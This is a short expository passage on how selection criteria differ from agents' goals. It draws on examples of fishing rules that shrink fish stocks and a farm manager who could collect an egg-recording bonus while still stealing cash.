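None of these signs is conclusive. A company may continue a harmful practice because nobody has noticed that it is no longer profitable. Some objections to a new rule are also correct. A fishing association that opposes a higher minimum size may be protecting its members' income, but it may also be concerned that catching only larger fish favors slower growth, as happened in Conover's experiment with silversides.

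People who mistake a selection criterion for an agent's goals look for someone to blame. Suppose the fish in a bay get smaller each year, and the authorities accuse the skippers of greed and take away their licences. If the skippers were obeying the minimum catch size, new skippers who obey it will catch the same kind of fish, and the fish will keep getting smaller. The authorities may also raise the minimum size to protect the stock, which could strengthen the selection against fast growers.

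The opposite mistake is to keep adjusting the reward while an agent works around it. Suppose a farmer notices that egg money is missing and offers her manager a bonus for every egg he records. The bonus may help if he was careless. But if he has been stealing, he can record every egg honestly, collect the bonus and keep taking money from the till, so she needs someone else to count the cash.
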